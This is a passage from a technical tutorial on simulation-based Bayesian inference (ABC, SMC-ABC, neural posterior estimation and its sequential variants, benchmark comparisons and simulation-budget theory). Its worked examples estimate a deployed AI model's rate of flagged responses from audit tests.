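Analysts rarely choose ε in advance. They usually run a fixed number of simulations from the prior, look at the distances, and then pick ε (Warne, Sisson and Drovandi, 2020, *Vector operations for accelerating expensive Bayesian computations*). A common choice is to keep the closest 1%, which makes ε the 0.01 quantile of the distances. In the software described in R Documentation's *abc*, the "tolerance" is the proportion of simulations to accept, not a distance.

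Setting the tolerance by quantile guarantees a usable number of accepted draws, but the acceptance rate is then uninformative because the analyst chose it. In the test of ten behaviours, keeping the closest 0.1% would produce a sample that looks respectable even though the tolerance is 94 flags. It therefore makes sense to report the tolerance as a distance as well as the proportion of draws accepted.

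### Tightening the tolerance in rounds

Most draws from a uniform prior are wasted. In the 6-in-200 example, half of them have θ above 50%, where six flags in 200 responses are practically impossible. Sequential Monte Carlo ABC (SMC-ABC) uses early results to avoid such values. In *Adaptive approximate Bayesian computation*, Beaumont, Cornuet and colleagues (2008) give a version that works as follows:

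1. Run rejection ABC with a loose tolerance ε₁ until it has accepted, say, 1,000 values.
2. Pick one of these values at random and move it by a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with twice the variance of the accepted values.
3. Simulate at the new value and keep it if the result falls within a smaller tolerance ε₂. Return to step 2 until there are 1,000 new values.
4. Give each new value a weight equal to its prior density divided by the density with which step 2 proposes it.
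5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller tolerances, picking starting values in proportion to their weights.

The weights are necessary because step 2 proposes values near those that have already done well. Without them, the observation would count twice, once in choosing the proposals and again in accepting them. Sisson, Fan and Tanaka published an early version of SMC-ABC in 2007, and Beaumont, Cornuet and their co-authors showed that its weights lacked a likelihood term. In a test with a known answer, this early version covered the tails of the posterior poorly. SNPE needs a correction for the same reason.

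*Adaptive approximate Bayesian computation for complex models* (2011) presents an algorithm that chooses its tolerances as it runs. It sets each round's tolerance to a quantile of the previous round's distances and stops when the acceptance rate falls below a chosen minimum.

In the 6-in-200 example, if the proposals already followed the exact posterior, about one in nine simulations would produce exactly six flags, compared with one in 201 from the prior. That is roughly a 23-fold improvement, before counting the simulations used in earlier rounds. With ten counts, perfect proposals would raise the chance of matching all ten exactly from one in 10²³ to one in 2.5 billion, which is still too low to be practical. SMC-ABC avoids simulating at implausible values of θ, but even at the right θ a random simulator seldom reproduces many numbers at once.

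### Regression adjustment

The regression method in *Approximate Bayesian computation in population genetics* (Beaumont, Zhang and Balding, 2002) keeps the loose tolerance and corrects for it afterwards. The analyst fits a straight line that predicts θ from s among the accepted draws, then uses its slope, b, to move each draw to where it would probably have been if its summary had matched exactly:

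adjusted θ = θ − b × (s − s_obs)

With several summaries, each has its own slope. In the 6-in-200 example, the average θ rises by 1/202, or about 0.5 points, for each extra flag. A draw of 5.0% whose simulation produced nine flags, three more than observed, therefore moves down by 1.5 points to 3.5%. At ε = 3, these shifts reduce the standard deviation from 1.62 to 1.28 points, which matches the exact value to two decimals. The analyst gets the accuracy of an exact match while accepting seven times as many draws.

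The correction is weaker at larger tolerances. At ε = 20 it corrects the mean from 6.9% to 3.5% but leaves the standard deviation at 1.76 points. This is because draws that produced 26 flags have a spread of 2.4 points, compared with 1.28 for draws that produced six, and shifting them all equally doesn't narrow it. Giving more weight to close matches helps, and the R software has an option that models the change in spread.

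Adjustment can also produce impossible values. Even at ε = 3, it gives about one draw in 6,000 a negative rate. *Estimating demographic parameters from large-scale population genomic data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* describes this problem and avoids it by transforming the parameters. For a rate, the analyst could fit the line to the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and convert back, which always gives a value between 0 and 1.

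NPE descends from this method. Both use simulated pairs to learn how θ depends on the data, then apply that relationship to the observed data. But NPE replaces the straight line with a neural network and predicts the whole distribution of θ, including its spread, so it can learn from simulations that ABC would discard. The R software already offers a small neural network in place of the line. In *Generative Modeling*, Nareklishvili, Polson and Sokolov (2024) treat the simulated training set of a neural method as the counterpart of ABC's reference table, the stored list of parameter values and their simulated summaries.

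### What ABC offers in return

Rejection ABC has no network to train, so the analyst doesn't have to choose an architecture or worry that training will stop too early or overfit the simulations. The method fits in a short program that another analyst can check line by line.

Rejection ABC is also easy to run on many processors, because no draw depends on any other. Warne and colleagues contrast this with SMC and Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which the processors have to exchange results and wait for one another. They also cut the run time of a simulator of gene activity in 8,000 cells from 35 seconds to 1.3 seconds by rewriting it to handle all the cells together. When simulations are already fast, a rewrite like this may save more time than a change of method.

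The auditor can also reuse the simulations. If a second deployed model gets 11 flags in 200 responses, the auditor can select the simulations with 11 flags from the same stored 100,000. SMC-ABC lacks this advantage because its later rounds concentrate on one observation.

Finally, an analyst can see how closely the accepted simulations match the observation. If 500 of 100,000 simulations reproduce the summaries exactly, the tolerance has introduced no error. If the closest 500 are dozens of flags away, the posterior is probably too wide, or the simulator may be unable to produce data like the observation at any θ. A trained network returns a posterior for any data, without a comparable distance, so analysts need other ways to check it.

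## Sequential neural posterior estimation, step by step

Neural posterior estimation (NPE) trains a network on simulated data to turn any dataset into a posterior. SNPE repeats the training in rounds and aims each round's simulations at one observation. A single round of NPE has three steps:

1. Draw many values of θ from the prior and run the simulator once at each, which gives pairs of θ and x.
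2. Train a network that takes x and outputs a probability distribution over θ, written q(θ | x).
3. Insert the observation and read off its posterior.

In the simplest version, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. For the auditor with 6 flags in 200 responses, the input could be the number of flags, and the normal distribution could be over the log-odds of θ. The exact posterior is Beta(7, 195), so the best output for 6 flags is a mean of −3.40 and a standard deviation of 0.40. A log-odds of −3.40 corresponds to a rate of 3.2%.

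Training adjusts the network's weights to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over the N simulated pairs. The loss is low when the network gives high probability to the θ that actually produced each x.

### Why the lowest loss gives the true posterior

The coding agent that completed seven of ten tasks had three possible success rates, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If we simulate many agents from the prior and keep only those with seven successes, the shares with each rate will match the posterior, which is 0.2%, 36.7% and 63.1%. The next table gives the average loss on these simulations for three possible outputs of the network.

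| Network's output for θ = 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 (the prior) | 1.099 |
| 0.001, 0.099, 0.900 (overconfident) | 0.932 |
| 0.002, 0.367, 0.631 (the posterior) | 0.673 |

No other output has a lower loss than the posterior. To see why, we can split the average loss at a given x into two parts, as Thiele does:

average loss at x = −Σ p(θ | x) log p(θ | x) + Σ p(θ | x) log [p(θ | x) / q(θ | x)]

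The first sum doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the posterior. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Because this holds at every x, the network that minimises the total loss gives the right posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce.

This does not require computing a likelihood, but the argument assumes unlimited simulations, a network flexible enough to represent the posterior, and training that reaches the minimum of the loss.

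### Normalising flows

A normal distribution is often too simple to approximate the posterior. Deistler and colleagues introduce NPE with a simulator of a thrown ball, in which a low or high angle could produce a distance of 13 metres, but an angle in between could not. The posterior then has two peaks, while a normal distribution has only one.

Many analysts use a normalising flow to represent such shapes. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, define a flow by a simple base distribution, such as a standard normal, and a series of invertible transformations. To draw a θ, the computer draws u from the base distribution and passes it through the transformations, T. To find the density at a given θ, it runs them backwards and applies the change-of-variables formula:

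q(θ | x) = p_base(T⁻¹(θ)) × |det J(θ)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹. The determinant corrects for stretching, because the density falls wherever T spreads the draws over a wider range. In NPE, the settings of T depend on x.

The normal distribution for the log-odds is a very short flow. It multiplies u by 0.40, subtracts 3.40 and converts the result from log-odds to a rate. At θ = 3%, running this backwards gives u = −0.19, where the standard normal density is 0.392. The stretching factor is 1/(0.40 × 0.03 × 0.97) = 85.9, so the flow's density is 33.7, compared with 32.8 for the exact posterior. Further transformations could remove the remaining error. With many parameters, the determinant would be slow to compute for an arbitrary T. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) describes the usual solution,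 which is to choose transformations whose J is triangular, so that the determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

### Using every simulation

With 100,000 simulations from the prior, rejection ABC with exact matching would estimate the auditor's posterior from the roughly 500 runs that gave six flags. NPE trains on all 100,000. Runs with five or seven flags help determine its output for six, and even runs with 50 flags help the network learn how the posterior moves as the count rises. Papamakarios and Murray attribute part of their method's efficiency to this interpolation between simulations. NPE also uses no tolerance, which would widen the estimated posterior.

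In exchange, NPE assumes that the posterior changes smoothly with the data. Thiele describes ABC with a small tolerance as having low bias but high variance, whereas neural methods reduce the variance by assuming regularity.

This assumption can fail. Suppose the program that counts flags crashes in 10% of tests and then reports zero. Under a uniform prior, about 96% of reported zeros come from crashes, so a zero is weak evidence about θ and the posterior mean is 48%. For one flag, the posterior mean is 1%. A network trained on few simulations may smooth over this jump and give inaccurate posteriors for very low counts. Rejection ABC with exact matching would get the posteriors for zero and one flag right, since it estimates each one only from simulations that produced the same count.

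NPE can also learn its own summary statistics. An embedding network compresses the raw data to a short list of numbers and passes them to the network that outputs the posterior, and the analyst trains the two together. Greenberg, Nonnenmacher and Macke (2019), in *Automatic Posterior Transformation for Likelihood-free Inference*, tested this on a simulator of predators and prey. With clean population counts, a network that read the whole time series gave almost the same posterior as one that used nine standard summaries. After they added measurement noise, the summaries gave broader posteriors that lay further from the true parameters. But Deistler and colleagues warn that a large embedding network may need many simulations to train.

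### Training in rounds

NPE learns posteriors for all possible datasets, although the auditor may have only one. Like rejection ABC, it spends most of its simulations on rates that could hardly have produced six flags. SNPE therefore draws θ from a proposal distribution, g(θ), that it updates after each round:

1. Set g(θ) equal to the prior.
2. Draw a batch of values from g and run the simulator once at each.
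3. Train the network on the simulated pairs, with a correction for the fact that θ came from g and not from the prior.
4. Insert the observation into the network and use the resulting posterior as the new g.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the posterior settles or the simulation budget runs out.

After a good first round, most of the auditor's proposals would lie between 1% and 7%. Papamakarios and Murray typically needed four to six rounds of 200 to 500 simulations each in their experiments to learn a normal approximation to the posterior. Narrowing the range of θ also simplifies the relationship the network has to learn, so they could use a smaller network.

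### The bias from drawing near the answer

Without the correction in step 3, the network would converge to the wrong distribution. When θ comes from g, the pairs have joint density g(θ) × p(x | θ). Among the pairs with a given x, the density of θ is therefore g(θ) × p(x | θ) / p_g(x), where p_g(x) is the overall probability of x under the proposal. Bayes' rule lets us replace p(x | θ) with p(θ | x) × p(x) / p(θ), which gives:

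p_g(θ | x) = p(θ | x) × [g(θ) / p(θ)] × [p(x) / p_g(x)]

The last factor doesn't depend on θ, so the network learns a distribution proportional to the true posterior multiplied by g(θ)/p(θ). This is the posterior under the prior g.

Suppose the auditor's first round finds the exact posterior, Beta(7, 195), and the second round uses it as the proposal. Training on the second round's pairs with the ordinary loss would count the six flags twice and give Beta(13, 389), the posterior for 12 flags in 400 responses. If the auditor continued this way, the tenth round would give the posterior for 60 flags in 2,000 responses. Its standard deviation would be 0.38 percentage points instead of 1.28, although the deployed model had answered only 200 prompts.

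There are four main corrections for this bias.

| Correction | Common name | What it changes | Proposals allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing out the proposal | SNPE-A | The network's output, after training | A single normal distribution |
| Importance weights | SNPE-B | How much each pair counts in the loss | Any |
| Automatic posterior transformation | APT or SNPE-C | The distribution that the loss compares with the pairs | Any |
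| Truncated proposals | TSNPE | The proposal, so that the ordinary loss is correct | The prior, cut off outside a chosen region |

### Dividing out the proposal

Papamakarios and Murray train with the ordinary loss and then multiply the network's output by p(θ)/g(θ). In the example, this turns Beta(13, 389) back into Beta(7, 195). They use a normal proposal, a uniform or normal prior, and a network that outputs a mixture of normals, so that the result has an exact formula.

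The division magnifies the network's errors. For example, if the prior is flat and the proposal already equals the true posterior, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.40, the network should output a standard deviation of 0.283. We divide by subtracting the proposal's inverse variance from the network's: 1/0.283² − 1/0.40² ≈ 6.25, which corresponds to the correct standard deviation of 0.40. If the network outputs 0.30 instead, the division gives 0.45, so a 6% error becomes a 13% error. If it outputs 0.41, the subtraction gives a negative variance, which no distribution can have.

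Papamakarios and Murray report that they rarely got a negative variance, and that it usually meant they had set up the algorithm badly. But according to *Sequential Neural Likelihood* (2018), which both co-wrote, the algorithm can't recover from one and has to stop early. In one test by Greenberg and colleagues, it stopped after the sixth round.

Restricting the proposal to a single normal distribution is also a problem when the posterior has two peaks. For the ball thrown 13 metres, a normal wide enough to cover both the low and the high angles would waste many simulations on the angles in between.

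### Importance weights

*Flexible statistical inference for mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2017), by Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues, corrects the loss instead of the output. Each pair's term in the loss is weighted by p(θ)/g(θ), like the accepted values in SMC-ABC. The network then learns the true posterior directly, without a division that could produce a negative variance.

However, a few pairs may dominate the loss. With a uniform prior and Beta(7, 195) as the proposal, one draw at θ = 10% has as much weight as about 1,500 draws at 3%. Only about one draw in 7,300 lies above 10%. A round of 1,000 simulations will therefore usually contain no such draw, but if it contains one, that pair may outweigh all the others combined. Greenberg and colleagues found that such weights made learning slow or inaccurate. On a test problem whose posterior consists of two crescents, the weighted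 method failed to capture their shape after ten rounds of 1,000 simulations.

Analysts can limit the weights by drawing some values from the prior. If one draw in ten comes from the prior, g(θ) is never less than a tenth of p(θ), so no weight can exceed 10. But those draws are as poorly targeted as the draws in ordinary NPE.

### Automatic posterior transformation

Greenberg and colleagues apply the bias formula during training. The network outputs an estimate of the true posterior, q(θ | x), and the loss uses a transformed version of it:

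q_g(θ | x) = q(θ | x) × g(θ) / p(θ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the result add up to one. The simulated pairs follow the biased distribution, so the loss is lowest when q_g matches that distribution, which happens when q is the true posterior. In the auditor's second round, an output of Beta(7, 195) becomes Beta(13, 389) inside the loss and fits the pairs. The analyst then uses the untransformed output. Data from every round can be combined by adding their losses, which isn't possible when the proposal is divided out afterwards.

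For most flows, Z(x) is an integral without a formula. The "atomic" version of the method avoids it by training on multiple-choice problems. Each problem contains one simulated x and a short list of θ values, one of which produced it. The probability that the network assigns to candidate θᵢ is:

[q(θᵢ | x) / p(θᵢ)] / Σⱼ [q(θⱼ | x) / p(θⱼ)]

If x is six flags and the candidates are 2%, 4% and 8%, the correct probabilities are 46%, 53% and 1%. By training on many such lists, the network learns the relative posterior density of any two values, and therefore the shape of the whole posterior.

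Comparing every candidate with every x in a training batch makes the computation grow with the square of the batch size. *nbi* (2023), which describes a software package for astronomers, gives this as a reason to avoid the method for large batches. Greenberg and colleagues saw no difference in running time between 10 and 100 candidates, and in two of their problems the simulations took longer than everything else. When each simulation is a set of calls to a language model, the extra computation in training is unlikely to matter.

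### Leakage outside the prior

A more serious problem is that the multiple-choice probabilities depend only on ratios. If the network's density were ten times too low at 2%, 4% and 8%, the probabilities would still be 46%, 53% and 1%. The network could have placed the missing 90% of its probability where no candidates are ever drawn, such as at rates below zero, which is known as leakage.

With few parameters, leakage is only a nuisance, because the analyst can discard draws outside the prior's bounds. Greenberg and colleagues noticed that leakage grew over many rounds but found no harm to the posterior's shape within the bounds. With many parameters, leakage can make the method unusable. In *Truncated proposals for scalable and hassle-free simulation-based inference*, Deistler, Gonçalves and Macke (2022) applied APT to a 31-parameter simulator of a nerve circuit in a crab. After the second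 round, only 0.02% of the draws from the estimated posterior lay within the prior's bounds. After the third, the share rounded to 0.0000%, and a fourth round would have taken too much computation.

For a behavioural rate, using log-odds rules out values below 0 or above 1, but the network can still place probability in regions that contain no training data. When Deistler and colleagues forced the crab model's parameters into their allowed ranges, the leaked probability piled up at the edges and produced a spike at the upper bound of one parameter. Simulations from the resulting posterior matched the data poorly. A similar spike at a rate of zero could lead an auditor to believe a deployed model never misbehaves.

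### Truncated proposals

Deistler, Gonçalves and Macke avoid both the bias and the leakage by changing the proposal. Their method, TSNPE, draws θ from the prior but discards it before simulation if it lies outside the region that holds nearly all of the current posterior, for example 99.99%. Within the region, g(θ)/p(θ) is constant, so it doesn't change the shape of the posterior in the bias formula. The analyst can then use the ordinary NPE loss in every round. That loss penalises leakage, because probability placed outside the region leaves less for the values of θ that produced the data.

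In the 6-in-200 example, the region runs from about 0.4% to 10%. About one prior draw in ten falls inside it, and the other nine take almost no compute because they are rejected before simulation. About one simulation in 20 then gives exactly six flags, compared with one in 201 when proposals come from the prior and one in nine when they follow the posterior. Truncation therefore focuses the simulations less sharply than the other corrections can.

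On the crab circuit, TSNPE ran for 13 rounds without trouble, and simulations from its posterior closely matched the recorded data. *Simulation-based inference of black hole ringdowns in the time domain* (2024) also uses TSNPE, because truncation gave more stable results than drawing directly from the last posterior. In that paper, training ends when the new region covers more than 80% of the previous one.

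Truncation has three weaknesses of its own:

- **Lost regions.** If an early posterior misses part of the true one, later rounds will not simulate there. The early posterior must therefore be at least as broad as the truth, which the analyst has to check.
- **Clipped tails.** The method leaves out a little of the posterior on purpose. The effect was negligible on the benchmark tasks that Deistler and his co-authors tried, but truncation is a poor choice for an auditor who wants to know whether there is a one-in-10,000 chance that the rate exceeds 10%.
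- **Rejected draws.** *Simulation-based inference for neutron star pulse profile modeling* (2026) notes that almost every draw is rejected when the region is a small part of the prior. With ten separate rates, each confined to a tenth of its range, only one prior draw in ten billion would be kept.

The usual remedy for the last problem is to draw candidates from the current posterior and resample them so that they follow the truncated prior. Deistler and his co-authors use 1,024 candidates for each value they keep. With too few candidates, the proposals become too narrow, and each later round narrows them further.

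*Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) combines truncation with a network already trained on tables of data, so the network does not need retraining between rounds. But checking whether a candidate lies inside the region requires computing the candidate's density, which can be slow with this model.

If the likelihood is available but slow to compute, the analyst can also correct the final draws. *nbi* uses the ordinary loss in every round and then weights each draw from the network by the prior times the likelihood, divided by the network's density. When the network is badly wrong, nearly all the weight falls on a few draws, so the analyst can see that the result is unreliable.

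### What sequential training gives up

A network trained by single-round NPE is amortised. If the next version of the deployed model gets 40 flags in 200 responses, the auditor can input 40 and get a posterior in well under a second. SNPE trains the network mostly on simulations with rates near 3%, so the network's output for 40 flags would be unreliable. *Fast Bayesian Updating of the Neutron-Star Equation of State* (2026) also notes that TSNPE requires a new series of rounds for a new observation.

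The choice therefore depends partly on how many observations the auditor expects. In *Is cosmic birefringence due to dark energy or dark matter?* (2026), 13 rounds of TSNPE with 28,600 simulations closely reproduced the posterior from NPE with 100,000. At those numbers, SNPE needs fewer simulations in total than NPE for up to three observations, but more from the fourth onward. A company that tests a new version every month would reach four observations within half a year.

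Small changes may not need new rounds. *Scalable inference with Autoregressive Neural Ratio Estimation* (2023) explains that truncating the prior leaves its shape unchanged inside the region, so the network remains amortised there. If the new version gets seven flags instead of six, more than 99.9% of its posterior still lies between 0.4% and 10%, so the auditor can reuse the network.

Amortisation covers new observations but not a new simulator. If the auditor replaces the judge with one that makes different mistakes, the old simulations no longer describe the test. In arrangement B, where the simulator is a stand-in for the deployed model, a new version of that model may require a new stand-in and therefore new simulations, even for NPE. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of new simulations needed by adapting the old network. They compared four ways of updating the network's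 weights in tests on economic models. Some settings required less computation, but none of the four methods was consistently more accurate.

Sequential training also makes it harder to test whether the posteriors are overconfident, because the standard tests need posteriors for many simulated observations. Thiele therefore recommends sequential training mainly when the data are much more informative than the prior, and prefers amortised methods for many cosmology problems, where the data may narrow the prior only modestly.

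### Estimating likelihoods and ratios instead

Two related methods train a network to estimate part of Bayes' rule rather than the posterior itself. Neural likelihood estimation learns p(x | θ), using the same loss as NPE with x and θ swapped. Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell real pairs, in which θ produced x, from pairs that the analyst has shuffled at random. If c is the classifier's probability that a pair is real, then at the lowest loss:

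c / (1 − c) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

For example, let x be a single response and θ the probability that it is flagged. With a uniform prior on θ, half of all simulated responses are flagged. For a flagged response and θ = 0.8, the ratio is therefore 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the classifier should output 0.615. Multiplying this ratio by the prior density gives the posterior density.

These methods suit tests with many independent responses, because the analyst can train on single responses and multiply the likelihoods:

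p(θ | x₁, …, x_N) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(x_N | θ)

The posteriors from NPE can't simply be multiplied, because each includes the prior and the product for 200 responses would include it 200 times. Dividing out the extra copies is possible in principle. But Thiele shows that the product is inaccurate even with a uniform prior, where the extra copies should make no difference, because the network slightly rounds off the prior's sharp edges and multiplication magnifies this error.

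Likelihood errors also multiply. If the network's likelihood at some θ is 1% too high for every response, the product for 200 responses is about 7.3 times the correct value.

The choice of proposal doesn't bias the shape of the posterior in either method. The likelihood at a given θ doesn't depend on how often the analyst simulates there, and changing the proposal affects the ratio only through p(x), which doesn't depend on θ. Sequential versions can therefore draw θ from any proposal that covers the posterior, without the corrections that SNPE needs.

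However, both methods need a further step, usually Markov chain Monte Carlo, to draw samples from the posterior. On the problem with two crescents, the sampler that Greenberg and colleagues used with likelihood estimation often found only one of them. Likelihood estimation also has to model every part of the data, including parts that carry no information about θ. When Greenberg and colleagues added many irrelevant numbers to a simulator's output, the posteriors from likelihood estimation became no better than the prior, while those from APT got only slightly worse. An agent's transcript contains a lot of text unrelated to θ, so an analyst who wants to use whole transcripts has good reason to prefer NPE or to summarise the transcripts first.

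## How many simulations each method needs

*Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues, 2021) compares eight methods, including rejection ABC, SMC-ABC, NPE and SNPE, on ten problems with budgets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulations. Later papers still use this comparison to test new methods. For each problem, the researchers drew ten true values of θ from the prior, simulated one observation from each, and gave every method the same ten observations.

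Lueckmann and colleagues chose ten problems whose likelihood they could calculate, because they needed samples from the true posterior to compare with each method's estimate. An analyst would not normally use simulation-based inference on such problems, and they say it is an open question how far the results apply to real simulators.

| Problem | Parameters | Data | True posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
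| Bernoulli regression | 10 | 100 yes-or-no outcomes, reduced to 10 sufficient summaries | One peak |
| Linear Gaussian | 10 | One noisy measurement of each parameter | A normal distribution |
| Two Moons | 2 | Two numbers | Two thin crescents |

Of the ten, the Bernoulli regression most resembles AI evaluation data. The probability of a "yes" depends on known inputs through an S-shaped curve. In an evaluation, the inputs could be task features such as length, and the outcomes could be passes and fails.

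### How the benchmark scores a posterior

Lueckmann and colleagues scored each method by training a small neural network to tell samples of the estimated posterior from samples of the true one. The score is the network's accuracy on samples it was not trained on. It is 0.5 if the two posteriors are the same and can reach 1 if they don't overlap.

For the auditor's 6 flags in 200 responses, rejection ABC with a tolerance of 3 flags widened the posterior's standard deviation from 1.28 to 1.62 percentage points. The best possible classifier would score about 0.57 at telling the ABC samples from exact posterior samples. With a tolerance of 20 flags, the classifier would score about 0.80.

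Small errors add up when there are many parameters. If ten independent normal posteriors were each too wide by the same 27%, the score would be about 0.70. If each were twice the correct width, it would be about 0.93. A score of 0.7 therefore indicates a larger error per parameter when there is one parameter than when there are ten.

The choice of score can change the ranking. On one Two Moons observation, rejection ABC scored slightly better than sequential neural likelihood estimation on maximum mean discrepancy, a popular alternative to the classifier score, with its usual settings (0.00729 against 0.00772, where lower is better). The classifier score reversed the order, with 0.794 for rejection ABC and 0.502 for sequential neural likelihood estimation, which agrees with how the two posteriors look when plotted. Lueckmann and colleagues traced the problem to a length scale in maximum mean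 discrepancy that was too coarse to capture the shape of the crescents.

### Results on three problems

*Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference* (2022) lists the benchmark's scores next to those of a newer method. Lower scores are better.

| Problem | Simulations | Rejection ABC | SMC-ABC | NPE | SNPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bernoulli regression | 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.863 | 0.855 |
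| | 10,000 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.678 | 0.614 |
| | 100,000 | 0.941 | 0.818 | 0.559 | 0.525 |
| Linear Gaussian | 1,000 | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.694 | 0.652 |
| | 10,000 | 0.858 | 0.829 | 0.552 | 0.544 |
| | 100,000 | 0.802 | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.507 |
| Two Moons | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.725 | 0.643 |
| | 10,000 | 0.847 | 0.707 | 0.606 | 0.554 |
| | 100,000 | 0.664 | 0.663 | 0.542 | 0.530 |

On all three problems, SNPE with 1,000 simulations scored better than rejection ABC with 100,000. But on the Bernoulli regression, SNPE scored 0.855 with 1,000 simulations, which is still too inaccurate for most purposes. It needed 10,000 simulations to bring the score down to 0.614.

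To match SNPE's score at 10,000 simulations, we estimate that NPE would need about 15,000 on the linear Gaussian problem, 34,000 on the Bernoulli regression and 65,000 on Two Moons. These estimates come from interpolating between the budgets on a logarithmic scale. The sequential rounds therefore reduce the number of simulations needed by a factor of 1.5 to 6.5. This is much less than the reduction from replacing rejection ABC, which needs at least 100 times as many simulations as either neural method on the two ten-parameter problems. Most of that larger reduction comes from learning across simulations, which single-round NPE also does.

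How much rounds help depends partly on how much narrower the posterior is than the prior. In the linear Gaussian problem, the posterior standard deviation of each parameter is 71% of the prior's, so NPE already simulates in roughly the right place. The relationship between data and parameters is also linear, so a network can learn it from simulations anywhere. In Two Moons, by contrast, the crescents cover less than 1% of the prior's area.

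Sequential rounds also help less at the smallest and largest budgets. At 100,000 simulations, NPE is already accurate on these problems, and Lueckmann and colleagues report diminishing returns from sequential methods as the budget grows. At 1,000 simulations, SNPE barely improved on NPE in the Bernoulli regression. The benchmark split each budget equally over ten rounds, so the first round trained the network on only 100 simulations, probably too few to learn a ten-parameter posterior well enough to choose where to simulate next. An analyst with a small budget may do better with two or three larger rounds.

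### When likelihood estimation needs fewer simulations

Lueckmann and colleagues found no single best method. In the Bernoulli regression, sequential neural likelihood estimation scored 0.634 with 1,000 simulations, nearly as good as SNPE's score with 10,000. If the ten summaries are available and the number of simulations is limited, likelihood estimation is the better choice for that problem.

The ranking reverses when the methods receive the 100 raw outcomes instead of the summaries. Sequential likelihood estimation then scored 0.987 even with 100,000 simulations, while SNPE scored 0.607. Likelihood estimation has to model the joint probability of all 100 outcomes, and the benchmark used a flow designed for continuous numbers, which probably models zeros and ones poorly.

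SNPE also did worse on the raw outcomes than on the summaries, where it reached 0.525. Pass/fail data often have good summaries, such as the number of passes for each type of task, so an analyst should give these to the network instead of training it to learn them from the raw outcomes.

### Was the comparison fair to ABC?

The benchmark's version of rejection ABC kept the closest 100 simulations at every budget and smoothed them. The researchers tuned this and other settings for each method in more than 10,000 runs, choosing values that worked well across problems. They also tried adding the regression adjustment described earlier to rejection ABC, which improved the results on some problems but worsened them on Two Moons, where one straight line cannot correct both crescents. The table shows ABC without the adjustment, so it somewhat overstates NPE's advantage over a well-run ABC analysis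 on problems with a single peak.

The table also leaves out computing time. Rejection ABC and SMC-ABC ran orders of magnitude faster than the neural methods because they have no network to train. The sequential neural methods took longest because they train a network ten times, and SNPE was the slowest. Lueckmann and colleagues conclude that ABC can still be competitive when the simulator is fast and there are few parameters and summaries.

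Gkolemis, Diou and Gutmann (2025), in *Fast and Robust Simulation-Based Inference With Optimization Monte Carlo*, cite the benchmark as evidence that training often takes longer than simulation. This is true in the benchmark, whose designers deliberately made the simulators extremely fast, but they point out that simulation takes most of the time in many real applications. For an auditor whose simulator is a few lines of code, training will also take most of the time. Gkolemis and colleagues instead propose a method related to ABC that trains no network. It fixes the simulator's random numbers and follows gradients to the values of θ that reproduce the observation. This requires a simulator whose output changes smoothly with θ, which rules out most simulators that return words or pass/fail labels.

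### Why more data require more simulations

The 2021 benchmark measures accuracy at fixed simulation budgets but does not show how the required budget grows. *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation* (Frazier, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical answer for single-round NPE. In the paper, N is the number of simulations and n is the number of data points in the observation, such as the 200 responses in the auditor's test.

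As n grows, the true posterior narrows in proportion to 1/√n. The network's error has to be smaller than this width, or it will swamp the information in the data. Frazier and colleagues assume that the error falls with N at the best rate any method could guarantee for posteriors of a given smoothness:

network error ∝ N^(−β/(2β + d))

Here d is the number of parameters plus the number of summaries. The number β measures smoothness, roughly how many times we can differentiate the posterior before it becomes irregular. Setting the error equal to 1/√n and solving for N gives:

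N ∝ n^(1 + d/(2β))

Frazier and colleagues work through an example with n = 1,000 data points, five parameters, ten summaries and β = 10. The exponent on n is 1 + 15/20 = 1.75, which gives 1,000^1.75, or about 178,000 simulations. This figure omits the formula's log n factor, which would raise the total to about 1.2 million. The formula also has an unknown constant factor, so it is more useful for comparing problems than for deciding how many simulations to run.

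For the auditor's single rate and single count, with 200 responses and the same β, the exponent is 1.1 and n^1.1 is about 340. With ten parameters and ten summaries, the exponent is 2 and n^2 is 40,000. The number of parameters and summaries therefore matters for NPE as well as for ABC.

NPE's advantage depends on the smoothness β of the relationship between data and parameters. At β = 2, the network's error scales as N^(−2/(d + 4)). This has the same form as the formula Barber and colleagues found for ABC, with d in place of the number of summaries, so NPE would have no advantage in how fast its error falls. At β = 10, with five parameters and ten summaries, halving the error takes about 11 times as many simulations with NPE and 128 times as many with ABC. The comparison is approximate because the two formulas describe slightly different errors. NPE benefits from the extra smoothness because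 it learns the shape of the relationship, whereas the error from ABC's tolerance shrinks as ε² however smooth the relationship is.

Nobody has proved that the neural networks used in practice reach the rate this theory assumes. Frazier and colleagues justify the assumption by how well such networks perform. They do not analyse sequential methods, but they argue that their results are an upper bound on the simulations SNPE needs, provided that its later rounds improve the estimate.

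They tested the link between N and n on a more complex version of the steel problem, with three unknown parameters. They simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 data points each and checked how often NPE's intervals contained the true rate at which particles occur.

| Simulations | 80% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 (n) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 6,900 (n log n) | 87% | 95% | 99% |
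| 31,600 (n^1.5) | 84% | 93% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 (n²) | 80% | 90% | 95% |

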